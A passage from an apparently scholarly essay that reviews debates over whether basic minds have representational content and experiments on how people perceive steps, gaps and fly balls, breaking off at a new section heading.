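The two requirements are harder to separate than this suggests, because the signal a pellet triggers is false if it means "food" but true if it means "small dark thing". We can choose between these readings by looking at the receiver. Swallowing a pellet does the frog no good, so the snap succeeds only if it catches food, and the signal therefore means "food". Looking at the receiver can't settle whether the signal means "fly" or "food" in a pond where flies are the only food, but this doesn't matter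 for explaining the error, since the signal is false on either reading.

The philosopher John Haugeland devised a harder case. Suppose that most of the poisonous butterflies in a forest are yellow, and that the local birds have evolved to refuse yellow ones. Because of a quirk in their eyes, they also refuse a harmless butterfly with red and green stripes. Haugeland argues that we cannot say the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, because the detector in normal birds responds to both. He seems to be right about yellow. But refusing butterflies benefits the birds only when the butterflies are poisonous, so on Millikan's theory the detector's signal means something like "poisonous". Every bird is then wrong about every striped butterfly, so the theory does allow a whole species to be in error.

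Mann and Pain also worry that the dispute about the frog may be merely verbal. The two accounts of it run closely in parallel:

| What happens | Teleosemantics | Radical enactivism |
|---|---|---|
| A fly passes and the frog snaps | The signal is true | The response reaches its target |
| A pellet passes and the frog snaps | The signal is false | The response misses its target |
| A cell misfires just as a fly passes | The signal is true by luck | The response reaches its target by luck |

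It is hard to think of an experiment on this frog that would support one column over the other. Evidence that content explains anything beyond what selection and wiring explain would have to come from more complicated animals.

### A problem already solved?

Miłkowski thinks philosophers solved the hard problem decades before Hutto and Myin named it. In his view, hardly anyone who tries to explain content in naturalistic terms has equated it with covariation. He cites a definition that Fred Dretske published in 1986. By this definition, a fuel gauge's needle pointing to E means that the tank is empty if the gauge's function is to indicate the state of the tank, and if it does this partly by pointing to E when the tank is empty. If the needle sticks at E when the tank is full, the gauge no longer indicates anything but still has its function, so it misrepresents the tank. A visual system that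 malfunctions and produces a hallucination misrepresents in the same way. Miłkowski admits that Dretske's account has faults, including a vague notion of function, but he thinks it solves the problem in principle.

Engineers gave the fuel gauge its function, and people read it. Dretske needs biological functions to play the same part without an engineer or reader, and Hutto and Myin deny that they can. Miłkowski therefore shows that step 5 depends on a disputed judgement about functions, but he does not settle the dispute.

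Miłkowski also objects that Hutto and Myin apply a double standard. They accept that sentences are true or false, yet philosophers have no complete natural account of truth in English either. If the lack of an account is a reason to deny content in frogs, it is also a reason to deny it in language. But the claim that nothing is ever true or false undermines itself, since whoever makes it offers it as true. Miłkowski concludes that Hutto and Myin must either accept content in both frogs and language or reject it in both, and that rejecting it in both is hopeless.

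Alksnis (2016), in a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, makes the same point from the opposite direction and would like Hutto and Myin to give up content altogether. Hutto and Myin say that language has content because it depends on shared social practices. But eating with chopsticks is also a shared social practice, and it doesn't seem to produce any content. Alksnis says they need to explain the difference. In another of the *Evolving Enactivism* posts, Hutto and Myin say that an advantage of their view is that they don't have to face the hard problem. That holds for basic minds, but the problem returns once children can say something false. Hutto and Myin do have an account of how content arises with language, and Heras-Escribano (2025), in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, takes up the same question from the perspective of ecological psychology.

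The charge of a double standard is fair, but it shows only that both sides still have something to explain. It gives no positive reason to think that frogs' mental states have content.

### Content as a matter of organisation

Hutto and Myin infer that if covariation isn't content, then representations would have to carry some richer kind of information, which science has not found. In his *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, Mohan Matthen says this does not follow, because the information can be ordinary covariation that becomes content through the way the rest of the system treats it.

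If Sally believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off, we expect her to conclude that the match is off. Covariation doesn't guarantee this, since each belief could vary reliably with the facts without the two ever leading her to a third. Sally draws the conclusion because she moves from belief to belief in ways that fit what the beliefs are about. Matthen holds that this is what it takes to have content, and that perception has content too. His example from perception is a brain area that becomes active when circles and lines are arranged as a face but not when the same shapes are scattered.

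He also cites Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, who studied what people perceive when sight and touch disagree. Their subjects behaved as if they averaged the two senses, giving more weight to the more reliable one. If sight puts an object's width at S and touch puts it at T, and their reliabilities are a and b, the combined estimate is

(aS + bT) ÷ (a + b).

Suppose sight gives a width of 55 millimetres, touch gives 50, and sight is four times as reliable. The combined estimate is then (4 × 55 + 50) ÷ 5, or 54 millimetres. If the experimenter blurs the view until the two senses are equally reliable, the estimate falls to 52.5. Matthen argues that a system that combines the senses this way must carry content about the width and about how far to trust each sense.

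Content explains more in this example than it did in the frog's case. The formula is a sensible way to combine two signals only if both concern the width of the same object, so knowing what the signals are about helps us predict how they will combine. A radical enactivist can answer that evolution and practice have adjusted the strength of some connections, and that the formula is the scientist's description of the outcome. The same answer could be given for any orderly mechanism, so a more elaborate example would not refute it. But the scientist still needs that description to explain why the connections have the strengths they do.

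Matthen's other main argument concerns learning. The sea hare, a marine slug with about 20,000 nerve cells, can learn to withdraw its gill at a signal that has come before something unpleasant. Matthen calls this change a stored representation of a regularity, because it lasts after the signal has gone and so is not an ongoing interaction with the surroundings. He admits that it may be only an altered habit. He thinks a dog that has learned to expect food at five o'clock is a better case, because when no food comes it may whine, sit by its bowl, pester its owner or drool. One learned fact seems to control all these behaviours, and it is hard to see how rewiring each one separately could work as well.

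The neuroscientist Eric Thomson put a similar case to Hutto and Myin in the comments on their blog. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may then go months without singing. It sings badly at first, but gradually brings its song closer to the one it heard. Birds that go deaf before this stage never get the song right. Thomson argued that the bird must be comparing its singing with a stored representation of the adult's song. Myin replied that hearing the song changes the bird's brain, and that the changed brain then affects how the bird learns to sing. He said this process doesn't require the bird to store information.

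Myin's reply leaves out the bird's self-correction, which is what makes the example interesting. When its song differs from the template, the bird changes the song, so something in the bird functions as a standard for its behaviour. This standard works more like an order, which singing can meet or fail to meet, and isn't a description that could be false. The template is therefore a good candidate for content if content includes whatever can be satisfied or unsatisfied, as Matthen understands it. But the example doesn't settle whether basic minds have content if only truth and accuracy count.

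Other appeals to memory are less convincing. Neumann cites a study in which six- and twelve-month-olds looked longer at a new picture than at a familiar one, but only if tested immediately. If they had first watched someone take a mitten off a puppet, they still showed the preference a day later, though only after the experimenters had changed the design somewhat. Neumann infers that babies store experiences by context, and must therefore store them as something. But one memory trace can strengthen another just because the two formed together, whether or not either has content.

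### Content as explanation or as gloss

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) answers the objection that content explains nothing. Shea begins with something a system achieves reliably in varied circumstances, and keeps achieving because evolution, learning or the system's own survival has favoured it. He then looks for inner states whose relation to the world, either a correlation or, in map-like states, a similarity of structure, explains how the system does it. A state's content is whatever it must correspond to for the explanation to work. In the frog, the signal's correlation with small dark things explains how the frog feeds itself only because small dark things tend to be food. The signal's correlation with food explains this directly, so food is the better candidate for the content. Whether the signal is correct then helps explain whether the frog catches food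 or something inedible, such as a pellet.

Shea gives a principled reason for choosing one description over another, which Hutto and Myin said biology could not supply. They can still ask what the word "true" adds, since they too explain an animal's success by correspondences between its inner states and the world, but the disagreement is now narrow. If an animal regularly succeeds because an inner state corresponds to something, and fails because it doesn't, then calling the state inaccurate in the second case seems harmless, and most scientists already talk that way.

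Frances Egan would say that mental content is entirely a matter of how scientists talk. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises her 2025 book in three claims: no special relation has to hold between a mental state and what it is about, the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and scientists attribute content for practical reasons. On this view, the real explanation of the frog's behaviour is computational. It describes what function the cells compute from the pattern of light and how that leads to a snap. An ecologist may add that the cells detect flies, and someone studying the retina that they detect small dark spots. Each description connects the computation with what that researcher wants to know, and neither gives the one true content.

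Egan's view makes the hard problem less pressing, because a gloss needs only to be useful, not to have a natural origin. It also concedes much of what Hutto and Myin want. The radical enactivist chapter *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that views of this kind, if correct, give us reason to think that some cognition has no content. Unlike the radical enactivists, Egan holds that representations are real causes of behaviour, even though their contents are a gloss. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call these two commitments "uneasy bedfellows". If content depends on a scientist's interests, it is difficult to say what makes a pattern of firing a representation and not just a cause. In a 2026 review, Orlandi describes Egan's position as an alternative both to realism and to the view that representations are fictions. Egan is closer to Hutto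 and Myin than to Shea on the narrower question of whether a frog's signal is true or false apart from anyone's description of it.

### Objections from other enactivists

Alva Noë also rejects inner representations, but thinks radical enactivism is badly wrong. In *The enactive approach*, Noë (2021) says it reduces minds to something that isn't mental, and so eliminates what it should explain, which for him is the way the world is present to people and animals. For example, he thinks a squirrel finds out where the nuts are, whereas on Hutto and Myin's account, he says, evolution has merely set the squirrel up to be triggered by nuts, and nothing is present to it at all.

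Noë also finds a gap in their reasoning. Hutto and Myin argue that no inner structures with content underlie a basic experience, such as watching the sun rise, and conclude that the experience itself has no content. This follows only if whatever an experience is about must be represented inside the head, which is the view enactivists set out to reject. A person could be in touch with the sunrise through looking, turning and moving about, even if nothing in their brain represented it.

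The gap is real, but Hutto and Myin do not rely only on that inference. They could apply the hard problem directly to the squirrel's experience and ask Noë what natural facts make that experience accurate or inaccurate. He rejects the terms of the challenge. He says that explanations like those of physics and chemistry probably won't work here and that we should look for another kind of understanding. Hutto and Myin also say explicitly that things can look and feel a certain way to a creature without content, so it is unfair to say that nothing shows up on their view. One can reasonably complain, though, that they explain very little about how things show up.

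Roberts makes this complaint specific with the example of a plate. A plate seen at an angle casts an elliptical image, yet people see a round plate. Noë can explain this by the perceiver's practical knowledge, just as he explains the solid look of the tomato. Hutto and Myin reject the appeal to such knowledge as too intellectual, and they also deny that experience attributes shapes to objects. Roberts thinks this leaves them unable to say how any creature without language could see that a plate is round, or how seeing correctly differs from an illusion. They could appeal to behaviour, since an animal may reach for the plate in a way that suits a round object. But reaching successfully is not the same as seeing a shape, and they have no detailed account of how a shape is seen. Froese (2014), in another review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, agrees with Hutto and Myin about content but finds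 them vague on what counts as an organism, a skill or an interaction.

*Putting Down the Revolt*, an unpublished manuscript, argues more broadly that enactivist arguments persuade only people who already share their assumptions. It discusses a test where one doll puts a toy somewhere and leaves, and another doll moves it. Asked where the first doll will look for the toy, children under four typically name the new place, while older children name the old one. Many psychologists conclude that the older children can represent another's false belief. Some enactivists reply that these children have learned the social practice of giving reasons for what people do. Both camps can account for the result, but each judges the other's explanation by its own idea of what cognition is.

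This charge is sound when enactivists claim that their explanations are simply better. It is less fair to the hard problem, whose early steps many representationalists accept. Someone with no sympathy for enactivism can accept Hutto and Myin's argument as far as step 4, and will disagree with them only about whether functions can supply truth and falsehood.

### What follows if basic minds have no content

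If Hutto and Myin are right that nothing in a frog is true or false, whether the frog has representations still depends on what "representation" means. If a representation must have content, as Hutto and Myin assume, the frog has no representations. But Baker and colleagues describe looser uses of the word, under which it could still have them. The frog's signal carries information about flies, the information is useful for feeding, and the tongue mechanism can and does use it. A neuroscientist can call the signal a representation for these reasons without contradicting Hutto and Myin.

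Even if basic minds have no content, it does not follow that they do no inner processing, however content is defined. In another *Evolving Enactivism* post, Hutto and Myin endorse the view that a single nerve cell responds only to regularities and rewards in its immediate neighbourhood, which evolution has coordinated with events outside the body, and they extend this view to the whole brain. The view does not limit how much the brain does. The stages that Ullman found in vision, such as matching points from one view to the next, could all occur without being true or false.

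A lack of content would rule out inference in the strict sense, because an inference needs premises and premises can be false. Gibson's followers would welcome this, but it would not show that perception lacks intermediate steps or rule out an internal model. A tide clock's gears run ahead of the tide, and although people may call the clock wrong, the gears have no more content than tree rings do. The hard problem of content does not show that a frog or a person lacks a similar mechanism in its head. Whether either has one is a question for experiments.

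## Experiments on perceiving stairs, gaps and other possibilities for action

Gibson claimed that people see what they can do with the things around them. In most experiments on this claim, researchers vary one feature of the surroundings, such as the height of a step, and find the point at which people no longer think they can manage the action. They then divide that limit by a body measurement, such as leg length. If people judge steps in relation to their own legs, short and tall people should have different limits in centimetres but the same limit as a fraction of leg length.

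Researchers define the limits of what a person can do in different ways. Franchak and Adolph (2014) point out that some use the narrowest doorway a person can get through, while others use the highest barrier that makes a person duck. These limits are hard to compare because people often duck when they would have cleared the barrier anyway. Franchak and Adolph prefer to measure how the chance of success changes with the size of the gap or step.

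### Climbing stairs

William Warren published the best-known early experiment in 1984, described by Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* (2018). He asked a group of short people and a group of tall people which steps they could climb, and took each group's limit to be the height that people called climbable half the time. The tall group's limit was higher, but both limits were about 0.88 of the group's leg length.

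Warren compared this with a simple model of the body. Standing on one leg puts the hip one leg length, L, above the floor. If the other thigh, of length U, points straight up, the knee is at L + U. The lower leg, of length K, hangs down from the knee, so the highest step the foot can reach is

R = L + U − K.

If the thigh makes up 44% of the leg and the lower leg 56%, R is 0.88 of leg length, which matches the highest step people judged they could climb. The model leaves out strength and flexibility, which matter for some people. Jürgen Konczak and colleagues found in 1992 that leg length alone is a poor predictor of how high a step older adults can climb.

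Warren also looked for the most efficient step height by measuring how much oxygen people used on a climbing machine with adjustable steps. For short and tall climbers alike, gaining a given height took the least energy when each step was about 0.26 of leg length. When people chose by eye between pairs of staircases, they preferred steps of about 0.25 of leg length. Familiarity does not explain this preference well. Short and tall people use the same public staircases, so if they liked what they were used to, they would have preferred the same height in centimetres.

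This scaling did not appear in a later experiment, in which men and boys judged projected images of steps. Tall participants gave the same answers as short ones.

### Walking through gaps

In 1987 Warren and Suzanne Whang followed the stair experiments with one on gaps, whose results Warren (2021) reviews in *Information Is Where You Find It*. Small and large adults walked through openings of different widths, and the experimenters recorded the width at which they began to turn their shoulders. Large people turned at wider openings, but both groups began to turn when the opening was 1.3 times their shoulder width.

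In a second experiment, people only looked at the opening and said whether they could walk straight through it. Their limit was 1.16 shoulder widths, again for both groups. It made no difference whether they stood still and used one eye or walked forwards and used both. Warren suggests that this limit is lower than 1.3 because the instructions were slightly different. People walking naturally leave some room for their bodies to sway, whereas those in the second experiment had to say only what was possible.

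The ratios are easier to picture for two particular people. Suppose Ana's eyes are 160 centimetres above the floor and Ben's are 180.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Leg length | 80 cm | 90 cm |
| Highest climbable step (0.88 × leg) | 70.4 cm | 79.2 cm |
| Most efficient step (0.26 × leg) | 20.8 cm | 23.4 cm |
| Shoulder width | 40 cm | 45 cm |
| Starts to turn when walking (1.3 × shoulders) | 52 cm | 58.5 cm |
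| Narrowest gap judged passable (1.16 × shoulders) | 46.4 cm | 52.2 cm |

Ben can climb a 75-centimetre step and Ana cannot. At a 55-centimetre doorway, Ana walks straight through and Ben turns his shoulders.

These ratios do not determine behaviour in every setting. People who walk through several misaligned gaps turn their shoulders at some gaps they would normally pass through without turning, probably to keep their path straight.

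Researchers still use the shoulder measure. *Tracing affordances*, a 2025 review of experiments in virtual reality, reports that most of the studies it selected build on Warren and Whang's work. People can't bump into a virtual doorway, so if they turn their shoulders for it, they are responding to what they see. In one of the reviewed experiments, Jean-Claude Lepecq and colleagues found that people turn for virtual openings much as they do for real ones. In another, Zakaria Djebbara and colleagues recorded electrical activity from people's scalps as they faced virtual doors, and found that the responses to passable and impassable doors differed within a fraction of a second. The brain therefore seems to register very early whether a door is passable, though it could do this with or without an estimate of the door's width.

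### Body size in the light

These results show that people are sensitive to the fit between their bodies and their surroundings. A critic can accept this and still argue that people infer the fit by comparing the width of the gap they see with what they know of their own width. Warren replies that the light can give the width of the gap in units of the observer's own body.

The reply extends Gibson's point that the horizon crosses a post at the observer's eye height. Suppose a gap of width G is at distance d from someone whose eyes are at height E. Let α be the angle from the horizon down to the base of the gap, and β half the angle that the gap takes up from side to side. Then tan α = E/d and tan β = G/2d. If we double the second and divide it by the first, the distance cancels out:

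2 tan β ÷ tan α = G/E.

A person's shoulder width is typically about a quarter of their eye height. A gap of 1.16 shoulder widths is therefore about 0.29 of eye height. Someone whose limit is 0.29 of eye height can tell which gaps are passable without working out any width in centimetres.

Warren and Whang tested this by secretly raising the floor beyond the screen through which people viewed the gap. The raised floor reduces α, so the same gap has a larger ratio and should look wider. People did accept narrower gaps when the floor was raised. Their limit was 0.28 of eye height with the flat floor and 0.29 of their eye height above the false floor with the raised one.

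This is good evidence that people use the angle to the floor, but it does not show that they do so without an inner estimate. Suppose the experimenters raise the floor by 20 centimetres and show Ana a 42-centimetre gap from 5 metres away. The gap is too narrow for her, since she needs 46.4 centimetres, but the ratio is 0.30, so on Warren's account she will judge it passable. If her brain instead stores her eye height as 160 centimetres and uses it to calculate the distance, it will estimate that the gap is 5.7 metres away and 48 centimetres wide, and she will again judge it passable. The two accounts use the same equation and differ only in whether E is the unit of measurement or a number in Ana's head. The test also measured only what people said, so it does not show that they use the same information when they walk.

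In *Perception of Affordance during Short-Term Exposure to Weightlessness in Parabolic Flight* (2016), people adjusted a doorway on a laptop screen until it looked just wide enough for them, both on the ground and in an aircraft whose steep arcs made them briefly weightless. Raising the floor of the pictured room led them to choose a narrower doorway, as Warren's account predicts. They also chose a narrower one when weightless, even with the same picture, so the light from the screen was not the whole basis for their judgement. Weightlessness apparently changed where they felt their eye level to be. A Gibsonian can say that the relevant pattern extends across sight and the sense of balance, while a representationalist will say that the brain's estimate of eye level had shifted.

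Flying animals need another source of scale. Bumblebees of different sizes all begin to turn sideways when a gap is about twice their wingspan. A bee's body is half as long as its wingspan, so turning lets it through narrower gaps. Before a narrow gap it hovers and sways from side to side, making as many as ten passes when the gap is under one wingspan. Warren describes how this swaying could reveal the gap's width. A hovering body that tilts by a small angle ρ accelerates sideways at gρ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A bee that starts from rest and tilts by 0.1 radians therefore moves at about 0.2 metres per second after 0.2 seconds. Sense organs in its neck can register the tilt. Together, the bee's speed and the rate at which the gap's edges move across its eyes specify the gap's width.

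So the information exists, but this doesn't prove that bees use it. To use it, a bee must combine signals from its eyes and neck, so de Llanza Varona and Martínez's point that some later stage has to combine such signals applies here too.

### Changing the body

On Warren's account, something in Ana must still be set to her own proportions. If her shoulders were broader but her eyes no higher, she would walk into door frames if she used a limit of 0.29. Warren says people acquire the right setting through practice, a process he calls calibration. Experimenters can study it by changing the body and watching how people adjust.

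In 1987 Leonard Mark had people wear blocks 10 centimetres high under their feet and judge the highest seat they could sit on and the highest step they could climb. The blocks lengthen the legs, so a person can sit on a seat 10 centimetres higher, but they don't change the highest step the person can climb. In Warren's formula for climbing, L and K each grow by 10 centimetres, and the increases cancel out. The standing leg is longer, but the foot also hangs lower from the raised knee.

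Suppose Ana can normally sit on a seat up to 72 centimetres high, which is 0.45 of her eye height, and climb a step up to 70.4 centimetres high, which is 0.44 of it. The blocks raise her eyes to 170 centimetres. If she keeps using the same ratios, she will put her seat limit at 76.5 centimetres, when it is really 82, and her step limit at 74.8 centimetres, when it is still 70.4. Mark's participants made both kinds of error at first, underestimating the seat limit and overestimating the step limit. They became more accurate over a series of judgements, without practising sitting or climbing.

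Mark and colleagues reported in 1990 that people wearing blocks that lengthened their legs got better at judging which seats they could sit on when they could walk about or stand naturally, but not when the experimenters restricted their movement. The participants knew they were wearing blocks, so conscious knowledge of their longer legs was not enough to correct their judgements. A representationalist who explains the improvement by an estimate of body size therefore has to say that the estimate is largely unconscious and that movement updates it.

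Many psychologists already believe in such an estimate, which they call the body schema. Schettler, Raja and Anderson (2019), in *The Embodiment of Objects*, define it as an unconscious map in the brain, kept up to date by sensory signals, of how the body's parts are arranged and what they can do. On this view, the blocks make the map wrong and walking corrects it. Schettler and colleagues contrast this with radical embodiment, which says that no map needs correcting. According to radical embodiment, a person forms a new system with the blocks, a tool or an artificial limb, and learning means getting the parts of that system to work together.

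Ecological psychologists can also explain why movement helps. When a person walks or sways, the light at the eye changes in a way that depends on eye height, so movement produces the information needed to reset the limit. Both sides can explain the result for people who had to keep still, since restricting their movement would also deprive the body schema of new evidence.

Warren objects to calling the setting knowledge. He says that connections between nerve cells can suit a person's shoulders without being beliefs about them, just as a fish can swim without knowing the laws of hydrodynamics because its body and reflexes suit the water. This is plausible if the setting guides only one kind of action, but it would be less so if one stored value for shoulder width guided walking, squeezing, crawling and choosing a coat.

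Testing whether learning transfers from one action to another is more useful than finding another constant ratio. Some of the evidence supports Warren. People learn which gaps they can squeeze through by squeezing through gaps, and each time locusts moult into a larger body, they have to recalibrate how wide a gap they can step across. Jing Pan and colleagues concluded in 2014 that calibration is specific to the action, but that a change in the units of perception carries over to other actions. This would explain why Mark's participants could improve their judgements of seats without sitting down. The blocks had changed their eye height, the unit they used to judge the seats, and walking was enough to reset it. A representationalist can accept this, but would then have to replace a single map of the body with a stored eye height and a separate setting for each action.

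Tool use is harder for radical enactivists to explain. Schettler and colleagues report that after people use a tool, they may move their bare hands differently. A radical enactivist can say that using the tool changed the person's nervous system, as Myin said hearing an adult sing changes a songbird's. But Schettler and colleagues also cite evidence that merely imagining the use of a tool can alter the body schema, and in that case the person isn't holding a tool with which to form a new system.

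## Experiments on running to catch a ball

A fielder has several seconds to get to where a baseball hit high into the outfield will come down. Researchers call the question of how people do this the outfielder problem. Catching the ball seems to require an internal model because it depends on where the ball will be in a few seconds, whereas a step or a doorway stays where it is while someone judges it. If people can catch the ball by online control alone, the case for internal models in ordinary movement is weaker than it seems.

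### Three explanations

Most people first guess that the fielder predicts where the ball will land. Saxberg proposed a detailed version of this account in 1987. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* (2013) describes Saxberg's fielder as perceiving the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, using them to simulate its flight internally, then running to the predicted spot and waiting.

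The physicist Seville Chapman suggested a simpler method in 1968. It uses the ball's elevation angle, the angle between the horizontal and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. The tangent of this angle is the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder.

Suppose a ball starts at eye height and comes back to eye height T seconds later, and ignore air resistance. To stay up that long it must start upwards at a speed of gT/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its height at time t is therefore gTt/2 − gt²/2, or gt(T − t)/2. If the ball has a horizontal speed of v and will land exactly at the eye of a fielder who is standing still, it has v(T − t) left to travel. Dividing the height by this distance gives

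tan(elevation) = gt(T − t)/2 ÷ v(T − t) = gt/(2v).

The time remaining cancels out, and g and v don't change during the flight, so the tangent rises at a steady rate. The rate changes if the ball is going to land somewhere else. The table gives the tangent for three balls that start 40 metres away and stay in the air for 3.5 seconds.

| Where the ball lands | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
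| At the fielder's eye | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| 3 m in front | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 3 m behind | 0.44 | 0.95 | 2.34 |

The tangent for the first ball goes up by 0.43 every second. It rises more and more slowly for the ball that falls short, and faster and faster for the ball that goes over the fielder's head. After one second the three balls look almost the same, so a fielder who watched only the start of the flight would need very precise measurements to tell them apart.

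Chapman's rule also works for someone who is running. If the fielder in the second row runs forwards at 0.86 metres per second, they will arrive just as the ball does. The gap between them and the ball then closes at the same speed as in the first row, so the tangent takes the same values, 0.43, 0.86 and 1.29. The fielder only has to run forwards if the tangent's rise is slowing down and backwards if it is speeding up. They don't need to know the strength of gravity, the speed of the ball or where it will land. This strategy is now called optical acceleration cancellation.

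McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser offered a third explanation in *How baseball outfielders determine where to run to catch fly balls* (1995), partly because people seem to be bad at judging acceleration. They proposed that fielders run so that the ball appears to move along a straight slanting line. The ball's upward and sideways movements in the field of view then stay in proportion, and the fielder only has to notice when the line bends.

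A ball hit straight at the fielder is a problem for this theory, because it has no sideways movement and so traces a straight line whether or not the fielder is going to catch it. McLeod, Reed and Dienes add in *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching* (2006) that the two angles often fail to change in proportion even in the data offered to support the theory. They argue instead that fielders use two separate rules. Fielders use Chapman's to run forwards or backwards, and they run sideways so that they turn at a constant rate to follow the ball.

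### Running to ordinary fly balls

McLeod and Dienes (1996) describe measurements of fielders by Claire Michaels and Raôul Oudejans in which the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rose at a roughly constant rate until just before the catch, as Chapman's rule predicts. But a fielder who knew the landing point, and ran there at a constant speed to arrive at the same time as the ball, would see the same steady rise.

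McLeod, Reed and Dienes tested whether fielders get to the landing point early, as they might if they knew where it was. Five cricketers each took 40 catches from a machine that threw every ball to the same spot. They started from one of four positions a few metres away and had time to spare. Just before the catch, they were still moving at an average of 1.45 metres per second in their first dozen catches and 1.62 in their last dozen, but the difference was not significant. Evidently they were not learning to run to the spot and wait. However, two of the five did get ahead of the ball sideways and then slow down, and a fielder who has predicted the landing point could still time their run to arrive with the ball.

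Fielders also watch the ball almost constantly as they run. In *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, Postma, den Otter and Zaal (2014) put eye trackers on people chasing tennis balls across a gymnasium. On successful catches, the runners looked at the ball 95.5% of the time on average. A fielder who could reliably predict where the ball would land could look away, as Willie Mays did in the 1954 World Series when he turned his back on the ball, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. Postma and colleagues interpret the constant looking as a sign of online control, but accept that someone who predicts might keep looking too.

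Even professional fielders have trouble catching some balls. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes very high balls with so much spin that their horizontal movement speeds up after the highest point, when air resistance would normally slow it down. Their paths can even form loops. Fielders waver back and forth under these balls because, according to the paper, the optical strategies that usually work are misleading on such paths. A fielder who predicted the landing point by assuming an ordinary flight would also be misled. The wavering is therefore evidence against fielders having an accurate internal model of how spinning balls fly, but a cruder model could produce it.

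Skilled players also seem to know little about the ball's flight. Aguado and López-Moliner (2021), in *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories*, cite a study of balls that came straight at expert baseball players and took four seconds to arrive. The players thought the ball reached its highest point about a third of a second before it arrived, but it did so halfway through the flight. They had apparently confused the ball's height in space with its height in their field of view, which keeps increasing until the catch. These were conscious judgements, and the process that guides running may use more accurate information.

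### Changing the flight in mid-air

In 2009 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren, whose work on stairs and gaps began this line of research, tested all three explanations in virtual reality at Brown University. According to the university, eight varsity baseball players and four softball players wore headsets and chased virtual fly balls around a room 40 feet square. On some trials the ball's vertical motion changed abruptly in mid-flight, violating the laws of physics.

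The players ran forwards or backwards in the way that would cancel the optical acceleration. If they had been heading for a point predicted from the early part of the flight, they should have carried on towards it. If they had been keeping the ball on a straight optical line, they should also have changed their sideways running, because that theory links the sideways and upward movements. Warren concluded that people don't need a model of the world and its physical laws in their heads to catch a ball.

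This result rules out a forecast that the player never revises, but, as Aguado and López-Moliner pointed out in 2021, not one that the player keeps revising. If the ball suddenly drops, a player who is still watching will expect it to land somewhere else and will run there. Continuous prediction can therefore lead to the same change of direction as online control.

Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2014), who supported the straight-line theory, doubted in *Navigational strategy used to intercept fly balls under real-world conditions* that headsets of the time were sharp or fast enough for realistic catching. So they used real balls in a gymnasium and projected a field of moving dots onto the wall behind the thrower. Their eleven fielders ran more forwards at first and more sideways later when the dots drifted the same way as the ball, and did the reverse when the dots drifted the opposite way.

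The bending fits an optical strategy in which the fielder judges the ball's movement against the background. It is hard to explain with any theory that couples the fielder to the ball alone, or with one in which fielders work out the ball's true position in space and ignore the background. A representationalist can answer that the dots distorted the fielders' estimate of where the ball was going.

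### Changing gravity

If continuous prediction and online control lead to the same running paths, an experiment to tell them apart has to change something that matters to only one of them, such as gravity. Under stronger gravity the tangent gt/(2v) rises faster, but it still rises steadily when the ball is on course, so Chapman's rule works without adjustment. But a fielder who predicts when the ball will land has to assume a value for g, and will make mistakes if that value is wrong.

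Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, built a model that predicts in this way. The ball's diameter, s, divided by the angle it takes up at the eye, θ, gives its distance. Multiplying this by the rate at which the elevation angle is growing, γ̇, gives the ball's upward speed at launch. The flight time is twice the upward speed divided by gravity, so

flight time = 2sγ̇/(gθ).

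This differs from the time-to-contact ratio, which needs neither size nor gravity but assumes a constant speed. The model can multiply its estimate of the time by the ball's speed across the field to find the landing point. It repeats these estimates throughout the run, so it can respond to a change in mid-flight. Under normal gravity, the model's running paths are almost identical to those of a runner who uses Chapman's rule, so Fink and colleagues' experiment could not have distinguished between the two.

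The analysis covers eleven of the twelve participants, because one person's eye-tracking data were too noisy. Each participant chased 900 virtual footballs that started 40 metres away and landed 3 metres from the person's initial position, in various directions. Gravity and ball size were each normal, 10% greater or 10% smaller. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight. Participants kept running to where they thought it would land and pressed a button when they thought it had come back down to eye level. Nobody told them how well they had done.

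Gravity clearly affected their running paths, which curved more under stronger gravity when they ran forwards and less when they ran backwards. One phrase in the paper seems to mean that forward paths curved less under stronger gravity, but the main description of the results and the predictive model both match the pattern given here.

The model explains the pattern as a small error in timing. Take the 3.5-second flight from 40 metres again, now with gravity 10% stronger than on Earth. A runner who assumed Earth's gravity would expect the ball to stay up for 3.85 seconds and to land 4 metres too far back. The participants' errors were much smaller than that. The model fitted their paths best when it used a mixture of the two values,

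g = 0.192 × Earth's gravity + 0.808 × simulated gravity.

With this mixture, the runner expects a flight of 3.56 seconds and a landing point about 0.7 metres too far back, so they should hang back a little, as the participants did. A runner using Chapman's rule should have moved forwards.

Aguado and López-Moliner compared their predictive model with a simulated runner that followed McLeod and colleagues' two rules. Both reproduced the participants' running speeds well. The predictive model accounted for about 98% of the variation in speed, both sideways and in depth, and the rule-following runner for 94% sideways and 96% in depth. The predictive model had one extra adjustable number, the 0.192, so the researchers also gave the rule-following runner more freedom to adjust. It still could not reproduce the effect of gravity on the paths. The predictive model did not reproduce gravity's effect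 on how fast people ran sideways.

This is the best evidence so far that something in the runner is set to Earth's gravity. But it comes from a small group of people taking a few steps in a headset, without air resistance or feedback, and it counts against only one version of the optical strategy. The mixture also gives optical information about four times as much weight as the runner's expectations. Aguado and López-Moliner note that a combination of optical variables could tell people about the simulated gravity, so most of the information that guided the running may have been visible.

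The button presses depended more on expectation, fitting a weight of about 0.5 on Earth's gravity rather than 0.192. Ball size hardly affected where people ran, but they pressed too early for large balls and too late for small ones, as they would if they assumed a ball of normal size. The ball was out of sight by the time they pressed, so they had less visual information to use.

### When the ball disappears

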